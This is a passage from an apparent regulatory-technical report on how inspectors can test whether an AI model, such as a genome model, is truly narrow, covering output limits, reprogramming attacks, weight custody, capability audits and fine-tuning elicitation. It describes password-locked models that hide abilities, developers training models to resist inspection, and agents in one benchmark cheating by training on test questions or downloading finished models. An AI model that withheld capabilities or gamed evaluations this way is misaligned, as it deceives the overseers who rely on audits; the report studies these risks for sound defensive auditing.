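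| Eight seconds of uncompressed video, 1,280 by 720 pixels, 24 frames a second | 192 × 921,600 × 24 | 4.2 billion |

These figures are upper limits. English is predictable, so a real page carries much less than 11,000 bits, though still thousands. Many classifiers return a probability for every label, and as the row with the probabilities shows, each such answer could carry more than a page of text. The inspector should make sure that the program returns only the top label.

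At 10 bits per request, a cheat would need about 1,100 requests to send out as much as the page could hold. A hospital that submitted 10,000 scans a day would receive at most 100,000 bits a day, or about nine pages. If the regulator also capped the number of requests, nobody could comfortably use such a system to write software or hold a conversation.

But the number of bits does not measure how much an answer matters. Ten bits are enough to identify the best of 1,000 designs. Even if a model returns only a score for how well a virus would spread, a separate program could use the scores to search for a more dangerous virus by generating thousands of variants, keeping the highest scorers, altering them and repeating. Capacity limits therefore protect much better against general-purpose use, which usually needs long answers, than against a hazard inside the system's own field.

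### Giving an image classifier a new task

A system that takes photographs and returns labels can be made to do tasks other than labelling photographs. Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) showed this in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*. They gave new tasks to six networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 labels, without changing any of the networks' parameters.

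One task was to count white squares. The researchers put a picture of the squares, 36 pixels wide, in the middle of an image 299 pixels wide and filled the border with a coloured pattern. They let ten of the labels stand for the numbers one to ten, so that "white shark" meant three and "ostrich" meant ten. An optimisation program then adjusted the border until the network gave the right labels. In symbols, if f is the original network and g is the new task, the attacker looks for an input conversion h_in and an output conversion h_out such that

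h_out(f(h_in(x))) ≈ g(x)

Here h_in adds the border, and h_out translates "ostrich" into "ten". A single border worked for every picture in the task.

The reprogrammed networks counted squares with 97.6% to 99.99% accuracy, read handwritten digits with 95.0% to 97.5%, and sorted small photographs into ten categories with only 59% to 69%. Accuracy on the digits was still about 97% when their pixels were shuffled so that they no longer looked like images of anything. Elsayed and colleagues could also hide the digit and the pattern inside an ordinary-looking photograph. This lowered accuracy somewhat, but a person checking the inputs by eye might notice nothing.

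*Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* (2022) describes later work that reprogrammed networks across different kinds of data, and examines how much this flexibility depends on training. When Elsayed and colleagues tried to reprogram six untrained networks, five classified only 10% to 45% of the digits correctly, but the sixth reached 93%. They suggested that badly scaled starting parameters might explain the failures. Training evidently helps, but an inspector cannot tell from the design alone how far someone could repurpose a network.

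The direct danger is small. Each new task had only ten possible answers, and an attacker could have trained a simple network to do about as well on the small photographs. Elsayed and colleagues also calculated the borders using the model's parameters, which an outside user of a hospital system would not have.

Sequence models are more flexible, because a user can show them a new rule through examples, without access to their parameters. Evo 2 can do this with DNA, and so can some models of other kinds of data. Breslow and colleagues gave the same kind of puzzle to ImageGPT, which completes pictures pixel by pixel. It solved 43.5% with correct examples and 18.3% with shuffled ones. TimesFM, which forecasts series of numbers, solved 32.6% and 14.0%, respectively.

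A limit on input length would restrict this kind of learning. In the original experiment by Breslow and colleagues, the largest Evo 2 model needed 16 examples before it clearly beat always guessing the most common output. Each example took 17 letters, and the whole prompt was 280 letters long. A genome model limited to 200 letters of input might never learn such a rule, but it would also be useless for most genes, which are thousands of letters long. A short limit makes more sense for a system that scores small fragments.

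### Solving puzzles by making videos

Restricting a system to one type of output does much less to keep it narrow if the output is large and the user can give instructions in words. Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, tested this with Veo 3, a video generator made by their employer, Google DeepMind. They gave the model a starting image and a written request, with no examples or extra training (hence "zero-shot"), then judged whether the eight-second video carried out the task.

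Veo 3 made twelve videos for each of 62 tasks. It sharpened a blurred photograph in all twelve, outlined the edges of objects in eleven, completed a four-by-four Sudoku in eight and drove a robot to a marked area in seven. It led a mouse through a maze to some cheese in only two. It popped numbered bubbles in the right order only once, and it also succeeded only once at working out a rule from example grids and applying it to a new grid.

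One success in twelve matters when the user can recognise a correct answer, because ten attempts at that rate would produce at least one correct video 58% of the time. In larger experiments by Wiedemer and colleagues, Veo 3 solved 78% of five-by-five mazes within ten tries, while Veo 2, which Google had released only a few months earlier, solved 14%. But Veo 3 still did worse than chance on visual analogies that involved reflecting or rotating an object, and specialised programs remained better at finding edges.

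A language model may have solved some of the tasks, because Google's service used one to rewrite each request before it reached the video generator. Wiedemer and colleagues think the language model probably produced the Sudoku solutions, but they confirmed that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, could not reliably solve the robot, maze and symmetry tasks from the image alone. An inspector has to examine every model that handles a request, because an applicant could put a general language model in front of a narrow video generator and truthfully declare that the system produces only video.

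Other tests from the same period give conflicting results on how well video models reason. *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (2025) examined Veo 3 on 12 kinds of reasoning and judged it "not yet reliable" on its own, with particular weaknesses in abstract logic, strict geometry and long chains of cause and effect. *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025) scored OpenAI's Sora 2 at an average of 0.560 out of 1 and Veo 3.1 at 0.486. *Video Models Start to Solve Chess, Maze, Sudoku, Mental Rotation* (2025), which covered six models and 450 tasks, claims strong evidence that reasoning has emerged.

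The result that should worry an inspector most is that Sora 2, which officially only made videos, could answer written mathematics problems. *Thinking with Video* (2025) tested it on problems from MATH-500, a standard test, which it had to answer in a video. The answer was right in the last frame for 67% of problems and in the soundtrack for 92%, while leading language models scored 98% or 99%. If Sora 2's service also rewrote requests with a language model, that model may have solved some of the problems, but users could still get the answers through the service.

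Veo 3's developers trained it on web-scale data and let users type whatever they liked, so it is not an example of a narrow system that failed. The European Commission already treats the ability to generate video from text as a sign of generality. A scan classifier that accepts no instructions, returns one label and was trained only on scans would be far harder to use this way. Regulators should assess the restrictions together, because an output type that is safe with structured inputs may not be safe with free text.

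### Who can remove a restriction

Some restrictions exist only in the wrapper, the software around the model. The clinic assistant's limit of 1,000 words under fixed headings is a few lines of code, and anyone who has the model's parameters (its weights) can run the model without that code. Removing a genome model's input filter achieves much less if the model never learned English, because the model's inability to process English comes from the parameters.

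The sizes of the first and last layers are harder to classify. These layers are part of the network, but someone with the parameters can replace them. In *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines*, Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021) fitted new input and output layers to GPT-2, a small language model, and froze the layers that do most of the computation. For one image task, they trained about 0.086% of the network's parameters. They reported results comparable with those of fully trained networks across seven tasks, including arithmetic on lists, image recognition and protein classification.

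Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021) soon corrected this in *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*. They repeated four of the tasks and found that the result depended on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. With better rates, new networks trained in full scored 57.6% on the list arithmetic, against 46.1% for the frozen language model, and 77.8% against 66.3% on small photographs. The frozen language model still beat a frozen network with random parameters on every task. When all its parameters were trained, the language model did have an advantage on a harder image task, scoring 67.8% against 62.0% for a new network.

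Replacing the outer layers is easy, but in these experiments a cheat would have done better to train a new network. This is mildly reassuring about the genome model, although GPT-2 is far smaller. The modification test in the exemption claim would directly measure any advantage of modifying the genome model over training a new network.

### Keeping the parameters in custody

A restriction in the wrapper can still hold if nobody is able to run the parameters without it. This requires custody, meaning control over every copy of the parameters, and attested serving, in which the hardware proves what software it is running. A typical arrangement would work as follows:

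1. The applicant encrypts the parameters, and someone the inspectors trust keeps the key.
2. When a server starts, a protected part of its chip hashes the software and signs the result with a secret that the manufacturer built in.
3. The keyholder compares the hash with that of the version the inspectors approved, and releases the key only if they match.
4. The chip decrypts the parameters inside protected memory, and users receive only the answers.

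Attestation identifies the program but does not show that its restrictions are adequate, so inspectors still have to read the code. Custody also has to begin before training ends, because an engineer who copied a late checkpoint could avoid any controls applied afterwards. At 16 bits per parameter, the genome model takes up 80 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card.

Output limits make it harder to steal the model through its answers. The 80 gigabytes are 640 billion bits, so sending out the whole file would take 320 million answers of 1,000 DNA letters each. But a thief could learn something useful from far fewer answers by training another model on them, so the regulator would still want a cap on requests.

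Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* proposes chips that connect only to others on an approved list and that run a model for a limited number of operations before needing new permission. The genome model uses about 2.4 x 10^20 FLOP to read one human genome, so a hospital that reads 100 a week would need a weekly licence for 2.4 x 10^22 FLOP. The regulator could stop the model by not renewing the licence.

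Aguirre thinks the relevant chips already have the features needed for a first version, and notes that similar protections work well in phones. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a phone mostly has to resist thieves, while these chips would have to resist an applicant who owns the building, can open the machines at leisure and may have a government's help. Chip security has known weaknesses, so for now attested serving could reasonably support a domestic regulator that can also impose legal penalties. A rival state would also want guards and seals on the servers.

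Open release defeats all of these measures. Once an applicant publishes the parameters, anyone can run the model on their own chips without the input filter or the limit on requests, and the regulator has no key to withhold. Attackers can also use the parameters to calculate borders, as Elsayed and colleagues did. Breslow and colleagues note that Evo 2's developers have already released it under a licence that lets anyone use and modify it.

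If an applicant intends to publish a model, inspectors should therefore disregard every restriction in the wrapper and judge only what the parameters can do. Biologists will not welcome this, because they benefit greatly from open models. As a compromise, a regulator could first exempt the genome model for use on inspected servers, and later permit publication if the model passes tests that assume the user has full control of it.

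## Testing a trained model for general capability

Developers usually test a model to show what it can do. They pick tasks it should be good at, try several ways of asking and publish the best result. An inspector checking a claim of narrowness, by contrast, has to find out whether the applicant is right that the model cannot do most things.

Poor prompting matters more in an inspection than in development. A developer who prompts a model poorly gets a disappointing score and tries again, but an inspector who does so gets the low score the applicant hoped for, and nobody has much reason to repeat the test. Contamination, in which test questions or close copies of them appear in the training data, is less of a concern than usual because it inflates scores, which makes it more likely to cause a false alarm than to clear a system that isn't narrow.

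### Running a capability audit

A capability audit is a planned search for abilities outside the declared domain. The inspector chooses tasks, builds an interface that lets the model attempt them, sets a ceiling, runs the tests, and reports the highest success rate consistent with the results.

Most of the tasks should be easy. A model that fails university physics may still be able to add, so failures on hard questions show very little. Existing benchmarks are poorly suited to this. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) rated the questions in 20 benchmarks for difficulty. For any given ability, most benchmarks did not test it, and those that did tended to use questions around levels 3 and 4 on a scale from 0 to 5, where the best models differ. Inspectors would do better to write small programs that generate new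 tasks, such as mazes or sums. The applicant then cannot prepare for the particular questions, and the inspector knows exactly what population of tasks the sample came from.

The interface converts each task into input the model accepts and converts the model's output into an answer. A poor interface can hide an ability almost completely. Breslow and colleagues gave Qwen3 language models their hidden-rule puzzles in a deliberately unfamiliar format. One rule was to repeat the input, and the 14-billion-parameter model got it right in only one of eight attempts. Qwen3 models learn that rule easily when arrows and line breaks separate the examples.

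To check whether the interface is preventing a model from showing an ability, the inspector can run a second model, known to have that ability, through the same interface. Biologists call this kind of check a positive control. If the second model also fails, the interface is at fault, and the first model's failure is not evidence that it lacks the ability.

The inspector should set the score ceiling before seeing any results, since otherwise both sides will argue about what counts as a low score. Open-ended questions work better than multiple choice, where lucky guesses can hide a slight real ability. The inspector can also give the applicant a hash of the task set before testing, so that the applicant can confirm afterwards that nobody changed the tasks.

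### What a run of failures establishes

Suppose the model fails all n tasks. The inspector can reuse the formula for sampling training data, with p now standing for the model's true success rate. At 95% confidence, the upper limit on p is:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 failures, the inspector can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 1%. One success in 300 raises that limit to about 1.6%, and three raise it to about 2.6%.

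The rule assumes that the tasks are independent. If the 300 tasks are really 30 puzzles in ten slightly different versions, a model that fails one version will probably fail the other nine. In the worst case, the inspector effectively has only 30 results and a limit of nearly 10%. Breslow and colleagues allowed for this in their margins of error by resampling whole rules as well as individual attempts.

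More seriously, the limit applies only to the kind of task the inspector sampled. 300 failures at drafting contracts do not show whether the model can write software. Even within the sample, a 1% success rate could mean that the model occasionally succeeds by luck on every type of problem or that it reliably solves one rare type. The inspector should therefore examine each success individually.

The audit needs several families of tasks, with a separate limit for each. If the inspector calculates ten 95% limits, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 50%. To be 95% confident in all ten together, the inspector needs 99.5% confidence in each, which changes the 3 in the formula to 5.3. A 1% limit then requires 530 failures per family.

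Requiring zero successes would be harsh on honest applicants. A model that succeeds by luck on one task in 1,000 has a 41% chance of at least one success in 530 tasks, and is almost certain to have one across ten families of that size. Setting 1,000 tasks per family and allowing up to eight successes seems more reasonable, and still keeps each limit just under 2%.

### Breadth across human abilities

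No audit can sample every kind of task, so the inspector needs some reason to think that the chosen task families represent the rest. Psychologists have long faced the same problem when testing people, and *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) applies their solution to AI. The paper defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult.

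Hendrycks and colleagues use an established theory of human intelligence to divide ability into ten areas, each worth 10 points and split into smaller parts. In on-the-spot reasoning, for example, a model can earn 2 points for deduction, 4 for induction, 2 for understanding other minds, 1 for planning and 1 for inferring an unstated rule from feedback. GPT-4 scored 27% overall and GPT-5 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories.

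The total score would make a poor ceiling for exempted systems. GPT-4 was plainly a general-purpose model and scored 27%, and a system with perfect mathematics and reasoning but nothing else would score only 20%. Two inspectors could also give the same model different scores, because Hendrycks and colleagues specify kinds of task instead of a fixed set of questions. The ten areas are more useful as a checklist of what to sample.

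*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) criticises this definition for leaving open whether success under prompting is enough. An inspector has to treat it as enough, because an exempted model's users will prompt it too.

Nearly all the tasks need words, pictures or sound, so the genome model would score about zero even if it had excellent abstract reasoning. A few tasks could be adapted to DNA. For example, one memory exercise has the model add a number to a list and then reverse the list, which works just as well with DNA letters.

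### Scales of difficulty

Zhou and colleagues wrote 18 scales for rating both questions and models, covering abilities such as logical reasoning and verbal comprehension, and knowledge of subjects such as natural science. The language model GPT-4o rated how much each of 16,108 questions demands on every scale, and its ratings agreed well with those of five people on a sample. A model's score on a scale is the level of demand at which it gets half the questions right, leaving out questions that demand more on another scale than on this one. Llama-3.1-405B, one of 15 language models in the study, scored 4.3 for knowledge of natural science.

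The ability score depends much less on the choice of questions than an average does. Llama answered 62% of the natural science questions correctly. Zhou and colleagues calculate that adding many more copies of the hardest questions would lower the average to below 40%, while the ability score would stay at 4.3. This would be useful in a dispute between governments, because American and Chinese inspectors could write different questions and still expect similar results.

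The ratings also helped predict success on unfamiliar benchmarks, more accurately than the other methods compared. This is the best available reason for extending a conclusion to tasks outside the sample. If a model's reasoning ability is below 1, it should fail most tasks that demand much more than that. *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models* proposes a generality score that would rest on the same procedure.

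However, Zhou and colleagues tested only language models, using only text questions. Fitting the curve also requires some correct answers, so if a model answers every question wrong, the inspector can conclude only that its ability is below the easiest level tested.

Breslow and colleagues came close to producing such a curve for DNA. They sorted their puzzles by how many of the eight input symbols affected the answer. Evo 2's accuracy was almost perfect when none did, still above 40% for rules of middling complexity, and about 20% when all eight mattered. An inspector could plot the same curve for the genome model and see whether its accuracy stays high for more complex rules than Evo 2's did.

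### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of 135 small puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that measures progress towards AGI. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the design. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can press a few keys or click on a square. The games contain no words or numbers, and nobody explains the rules or the goal. Ten members of the public tried each game to confirm that people could solve it.

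A model's score on each level depends on how many actions it needed compared with a good first-time human player:

level score = (human actions ÷ model's actions)²

A cap limits the reward for beating the human. Later levels count for more, unfinished levels count as zero, and the final score is the average across games.

When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a standard interface that let it keep notes. It scored 99.9% with an interface that preserved its reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. An inspector who used only the standard interface would have underestimated the score the model could reach by about 37 percentage points.

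The gap can be even larger in a single game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had passed the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once OpenAI let it retain its reasoning and condense its history.

High scores can mislead too. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, nearly four times the previous record. But The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports much smaller gains on Witness, a private set of puzzle games. Opus 5 did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined its rules in a less familiar way. Guanghan Ning, who runs Witness, thinks this pattern is consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on similar games, though his test cannot show what data Anthropic used.

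The scoring formula also makes it harder for an inspector to show that a model lacks general capability, because slow success scores almost the same as failure. A model that takes five times as many actions as the human to finish a level gets 4%, and official runs stop at about that point. An inspector should remove the action limit and count completed levels. The designers aimed to reject levels that a random player would win more than once in 10,000 tries, although some opening levels are easier. Finishing a later level is therefore strong evidence of some ability.

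A small image network that used no language won a 2025 preview competition with a score of 12.58% on three hidden games. It searched efficiently by learning which actions would change the picture. Few people would call that network general, so a modest score on such games does not disprove a claim that a model is narrow.

The genome model could in principle play as well. Two DNA letters can represent 16 colours, so a full grid takes 8,192 letters, and six letters can specify any square to click on. But the model has no way to detect that the letters represent a game. Researchers already disagree about how much the need to read the grid limits language models. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception matters more than planning, while the ARC Prize Foundation points out that models have solved games in the existing format when given a good strategy. For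 a DNA model, the format would surely be the main obstacle, so a score of zero would show almost nothing about its reasoning.

All of these scores can be too low, either by accident or because somebody wanted them to be.

### What more access adds

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should at least let the auditor query the system and see its outputs, because these show how the system would behave in practice. The outputs show this only if the applicant gives the inspector the same model as everyone else.

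*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Bucknall et al., 2024) concludes that auditors can examine a model far more closely with access to its inner workings and development records. The table applies the paper's distinctions between types of access to a claim of narrowness, and adds a row for the probabilities that many models assign to possible answers.

| Access | What the inspector can do | What the inspector can conclude from failures |
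| --- | --- | --- |
| Queries only | Try many tasks and wordings | The system on offer failed these tasks when asked in these ways |
| Queries with probabilities | See how close the model came to the right answer | The model did not even lean towards the right answers |
| Parameters and internal activity | Calculate the inputs most likely to succeed, fine-tune the model, examine its internal workings | The model failed despite a determined effort to make it succeed |
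| Training data, code and internal test results | Aim the tests at whatever the model had a chance to learn | The most likely hidden abilities did not appear |

Scoring each part of an answer can reveal ability that scoring only whole answers would miss. Suppose a puzzle's answer has eight letters, each with two possible values, and the model gets each letter right 60% of the time, independently of the others. It will get the whole answer right in 1.7% of puzzles, compared with 0.4% by guessing. An inspector who runs 100 puzzles could easily miss that difference. But those puzzles contain 800 letters, and the model would get about 480 of them right, compared with about 400 by guessing, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. If the inspector could also see the probability the model assigns to each letter, they could detect even weaker tendencies.

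An inspector who has the model's parameters can also examine its internal computation. One common method is to record the network's intermediate values while it processes a task, then train a simple classifier to predict something from them, such as whether a maze has a way out. If the classifier succeeds on new mazes, the intermediate values contain that information, even if the model never gives the right answer. However, the model may not be able to use the information.

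Researchers have also identified parts of language models that detect a repeated pattern and continue it. Breslow and colleagues suggest looking for similar parts in Evo 2, but leave that to future work. Until someone does this, inspectors have no reference for what a harmless genome model looks like inside. They could reasonably use internal examination to decide what to test next. If it finds nothing, they should not treat that as evidence that an ability is absent, because the ability may take a form that the classifier cannot detect.

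*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of advanced AI. The lowest matches the best current practice. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and Brundage and colleagues judge the top two levels not yet feasible. A rival state inspecting the genome model would want the highest level, so for now it would have to accept some risk that the applicant had deceived it.

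### A test plan for the genome model

The inspectors should run the model themselves on the shared cluster, after confirming that the hash of its parameters matches the final checkpoint. English questions would waste time, so every test in this plan uses DNA letters. The numbers are illustrative.

| Test | Method | Result that calls for action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interface check | The genome model learns from examples to recognise promoters, the stretches of DNA where a cell starts reading a gene. A small network that the inspectors trained on the unrelated tasks attempts those tasks in the same format. | Either model fails. The inspectors repair the interface and start again. |
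| Hidden-rule puzzles | 400 new rules, eight puzzles for each, 128 examples in every prompt. Evo 2 attempts the same puzzles. | The upper limit on the model's score is more than ten points above Evo 2's score. |
| Unrelated tasks | 1,000 tasks in each of ten families, including multiplication, mazes, deduction and scheduling, with worked examples in the prompt. | More than eight successes in any family. |
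| Free generation | 3,000 sequences that the model writes without a prompt. The inspectors run the classifiers they used on the training data. | Any sequence that looks like encoded text. |

The promoter test is a fair check because Breslow and colleagues found that Evo 2 can learn this task from examples. If the genome model can't learn it, the inspectors are probably prompting it badly.

Comparing the puzzle scores with Evo 2's saves the inspectors from having to guess how hard the new rules are. If both models scored 42%, the upper limit for the genome model would be about 46%, which is well within the allowance, even if the inspectors cautiously treated each rule as a single result.

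The inspectors should also test Evo 2 on the unrelated tasks before they set the ceiling. If it succeeds more than eight times in some family, a genome model can evidently learn the tasks in that family from the examples, and the inspectors should replace those tasks. Otherwise they would refuse models for an ability that genomic training alone can produce.

The inspectors have the model generate sequences freely to catch English encoded as DNA. They could instead encode some English themselves and test whether the model predicts it well, but they would have to guess the code, and there are about 10^62 ways to assign the 26 letters to different groups of four bases. A model that had learned a lot of encoded English should sometimes write it unprompted, whatever the code. If it did so in one sequence out of 1,000, the inspectors would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example in about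 3,000 sequences. A careful developer who wanted to cheat might train the model not to do this, which is one reason to inspect the training data as well.

The whole plan would need about 3 x 10^18 FLOP, or less than two hours on one H100 at half its peak speed. Nearly all the work would be in writing the tasks and checking the interface. The inspectors could repeat the plan with several interfaces, and should count the model's best result in each test.

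If the model stays within every ceiling, the inspectors can report that its success rate is below 2% in each of the ten families, for prompts of up to 3,000 letters and without fine-tuning. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings include their assumptions and lapse automatically when any assumption no longer holds. A changed parameter file, a longer prompt limit or a new tool would therefore cancel the result, and the applicant would have to resubmit the model.

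## Testing what fine-tuning and added software can bring out

A model that stays within every ceiling in the test plan can later become more capable without any change to its parameters. Suppose its true success rate on some family of outside tasks is 2%, about the most the plan would allow. If attempts succeed independently, a user who makes 100 attempts at each task and has a program that recognises correct answers would solve 87% of the tasks. The user could also give the model tools, let it work for longer or fine-tune it.

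The inspector therefore has to test both the model the applicant submitted and what a determined user could turn it into at a stated cost.

### What cheap improvements are worth

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made an early estimate of how much developers gain from improvements after the main training run. Gains on different tests are hard to compare, so they converted each one into a compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with C FLOP reaches a certain score with the improvement, and developers would have needed C′ FLOP of training to reach it without the improvement, then

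compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

Most of the improvements studied had a gain above 5, and many were above 20. The fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. The table gives some of the estimates.

| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-off cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each answer, as a multiple of the original |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teaching a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | 1 |
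| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 |
| Running the model as an agent that divides up the work and learns from its mistakes | Over 10 on a programming test | None | 80 |
| Choosing the best of 100 solutions with a second model | Over 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 |
| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | 1 |
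| Fine-tuning on cleaned scientific data and taking a majority vote | Over 6 on two science tests, over 2,000 on two mathematics tests | 10% | Over 16 or over 64 |

These figures are rough because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and many of the gains are lower bounds that depend on which models other researchers tested. Each gain also applies only to a particular test. For example, a calculator helps with sums but not with contract law, whereas a larger training run usually helps with most things. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) adds that such a gain can depend on the amount of compute at which it is measured, so a factor measured on a small model may be wrong for one as large as the genome model.

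### Measurements from 2026

More recent results on language models are mostly consistent with this. ARC Prize reports that the software that raised GPT-6 Astra's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games from 62.7% to 99.9% also cut the cost of the run from $26,000 to about $19,000. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that Astra still scored 96.7% with that software when its reasoning setting was "none". An inspector who only gave the model longer to think would have missed most of the gain.

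How much added software improves a model also depends on who writes it. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), a small language model's accuracy on one platform rose by 17 percentage points with scaffolding it built for itself, and by 31 points with scaffolding built by stronger models. Inspectors should therefore have the best available model build the scaffolding, since anyone trying to cheat would do the same.

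Fine-tuning has become easier to automate. *PostTrainBench* (2026) gave AI agents ten hours on one H100 to improve small base models. In one case, an agent brought a four-billion-parameter Gemma model to 89% on a test of calling software functions, compared with 67% for Google's official version. Ten hours at 40% of the H100's full speed is about 1.4 x 10^19 FLOP, which is tiny compared with any compute limit. Some of the agents cheated, for example by training on the test questions or downloading a finished model instead of training one. If inspectors use agents, they will have to check for the same kinds of cheating, because a downloaded language model would make a narrow genome model appear to have broader abilities.

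However, *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no advantage in specialised scaffolds. METR, a research group that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, tested two models, and the scaffolds that Anthropic and OpenAI sell to programmers did no better than METR's own fairly simple defaults. So the first competent scaffold may bring most of the gain, and inspectors can probably stop after trying a handful.

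### A test with a fixed budget

Almost any large network can learn almost anything with enough further training, so no inspector can show that a model could never become general. An inspector can try to make the model general with a fixed amount of effort and, if that fails, certify only that the model remains narrow up to that level of effort.

For the genome model, 1% of the training compute is 2 x 10^22 FLOP, or about 14 hours on its 1,000 chips at 40% of full speed. This compute is twice the budget in the template claim. It is enough to train a model with 40 billion parameters on about 83 billion new items. At $4 per chip-hour, it would cost about $56,000.

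A 1% budget does not cover everything in the table. Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations took 2.5%, and fine-tuning on the cleaned scientific data took 10%. The more cautious budget of 10^23 FLOP, the MIRI draft's post-training limit, is 5% of the genome model's training compute and would take nearly three days to use on the same chips.

The test could run as follows:

1. The inspectors make copies of the model and fit some of them with new input and output layers for ordinary text. The others keep reading DNA letters.
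2. They fine-tune the copies on outside subjects such as English, programming and mathematics. They leave a few kinds of task out of the training, to see whether any improvement spreads.
3. They save each copy at intervals and score it, so that they know how fast it learned as well as where it finished.
4. They put the best copies into several scaffolds, with tools and repeated attempts, and give each task a fixed amount of computation.
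5. They do all of this to new networks as well, and compare the results.
6. They report the best scores and destroy the fine-tuned copies, which may be more general than anything the applicant could legally have built.

The scaffolding needs its own step because fine-tuning does not substitute for it. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) describes experiments in which models learned to imitate a scaffolded system. Models the same size as the one inside the scaffold performed worse than the system they imitated, though larger models, longer written reasoning or simpler scaffolds could narrow or close the gap.

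Each task should have a limit on computation rather than on the number of actions. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) compared scaffolds on a set of tasks for AI assistants. On one level of the tasks, a simple scaffold that reacted to each result averaged 22.0 tool calls per attempt, while one that planned first averaged 6.4. A limit of ten actions would have severely restricted the first scaffold but barely affected the second.

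### Comparing the candidate with a new network

The template claim compares the fine-tuned model's score with that of a new network trained on the same data. The inspectors can also compare how fast the two learned, and express the difference as a head start:

head start = compute a new network needs to reach the score ÷ compute spent on the candidate

Suppose the genome model answers 40% of a set of programming questions after 2 x 10^22 FLOP of fine-tuning. If a new network reaches 40% after 3 x 10^22 FLOP, the head start is 1.5, and the genome model's parameters add very little generality. If the new network would need 2 x 10^24 FLOP, the head start is 100, and the genome model's training data almost certainly contained something the applicant did not declare.

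The inspectors should train two new networks for comparison. The first should have the same design as the genome model, to isolate what the original training contributed. But a network of 40 billion parameters is far too large for 83 billion items. By a common rule of thumb of 20 items per parameter, the same compute would be better used to train a network of about 13 billion parameters on 260 billion items. The second network should follow that plan, because a cheat starting from scratch would. If the genome model beats the large new network but not the smaller one, its original training did contribute something transferable, but someone who wanted a general model would have no reason to start from it.

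Researchers who study unlearning (training a model to suppress knowledge it already has) make the same kind of comparison. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) counts unlearning as successful if the model behaves like one retrained from scratch without the unwanted data. Ideally, harmless fine-tuning should not give a retrained model the unwanted knowledge, but it tends to bring that knowledge back in an unlearned one.

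| Candidate after fine-tuning | New networks with the same compute | What the inspectors should conclude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low score | Low score | The model is narrow for this subject, up to this budget |
| High score | High score | The task is easy to learn and the candidate adds little |
| High score | Low score | The candidate has latent general capability and should not get the exemption |
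| Low score | High score | Something obstructed the fine-tuning, and the inspectors should find out what |

The result in the last row deserves suspicion, because the applicant might have prepared the model to resist the inspectors' particular method. If the model really did learn more slowly than a new network, it would be useless to someone trying to cheat.

The inspectors also have to train the new networks properly. A badly chosen learning rate, like the one that Rothermel and colleagues corrected, would make a genome model that really is narrow appear to have a head start it doesn't have. A threefold limit, for example, would allow the modest head start that a language model got from training on cellular automata. The inspectors could then stop each new network at three times the budget, after about 42 hours on the same chips.

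### Recovering abilities that a model withholds

The test works only if fine-tuning brings out abilities the model already has. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) checked this in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, using language models that performed well when the prompt contained a password and otherwise imitated a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the full ability without the password.

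With good example answers, the researchers usually recovered the hidden performance quickly. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single example was often enough to recover most of it. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Training on examples from one subject often unlocked others, even when the researchers had used a different password for each. This helps an inspector, who will not think of every subject.

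Fine-tuning did not always recover a locked model's full ability. When the example answers came from a weaker model, performance stayed below the true level however many examples the researchers used. On one task, finding mistakes in code, a large gap remained even with good examples. Reinforcement learning without any examples recovered most of the ability in coding but did much worse in mathematics, where the locked model started out so weak that it hardly ever produced a correct answer to reward. In a small experiment, models locked from the start of their training needed two to four times as much data to recover as models locked afterwards.

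Inspectors of the genome model are fairly well placed to run these tests, because a program that generates mazes or sums can also generate the correct answers. They would have much more trouble testing for an ability that exceeds what people can demonstrate.

Greenblatt and colleagues did not try to simulate a developer who deliberately defends a model against fine-tuning, but an inspector has to expect one. Cryptographic results show that some behaviour can be hidden from every efficient test. To guard against such behaviour, inspectors have only the checks on the data, the code and the training run.

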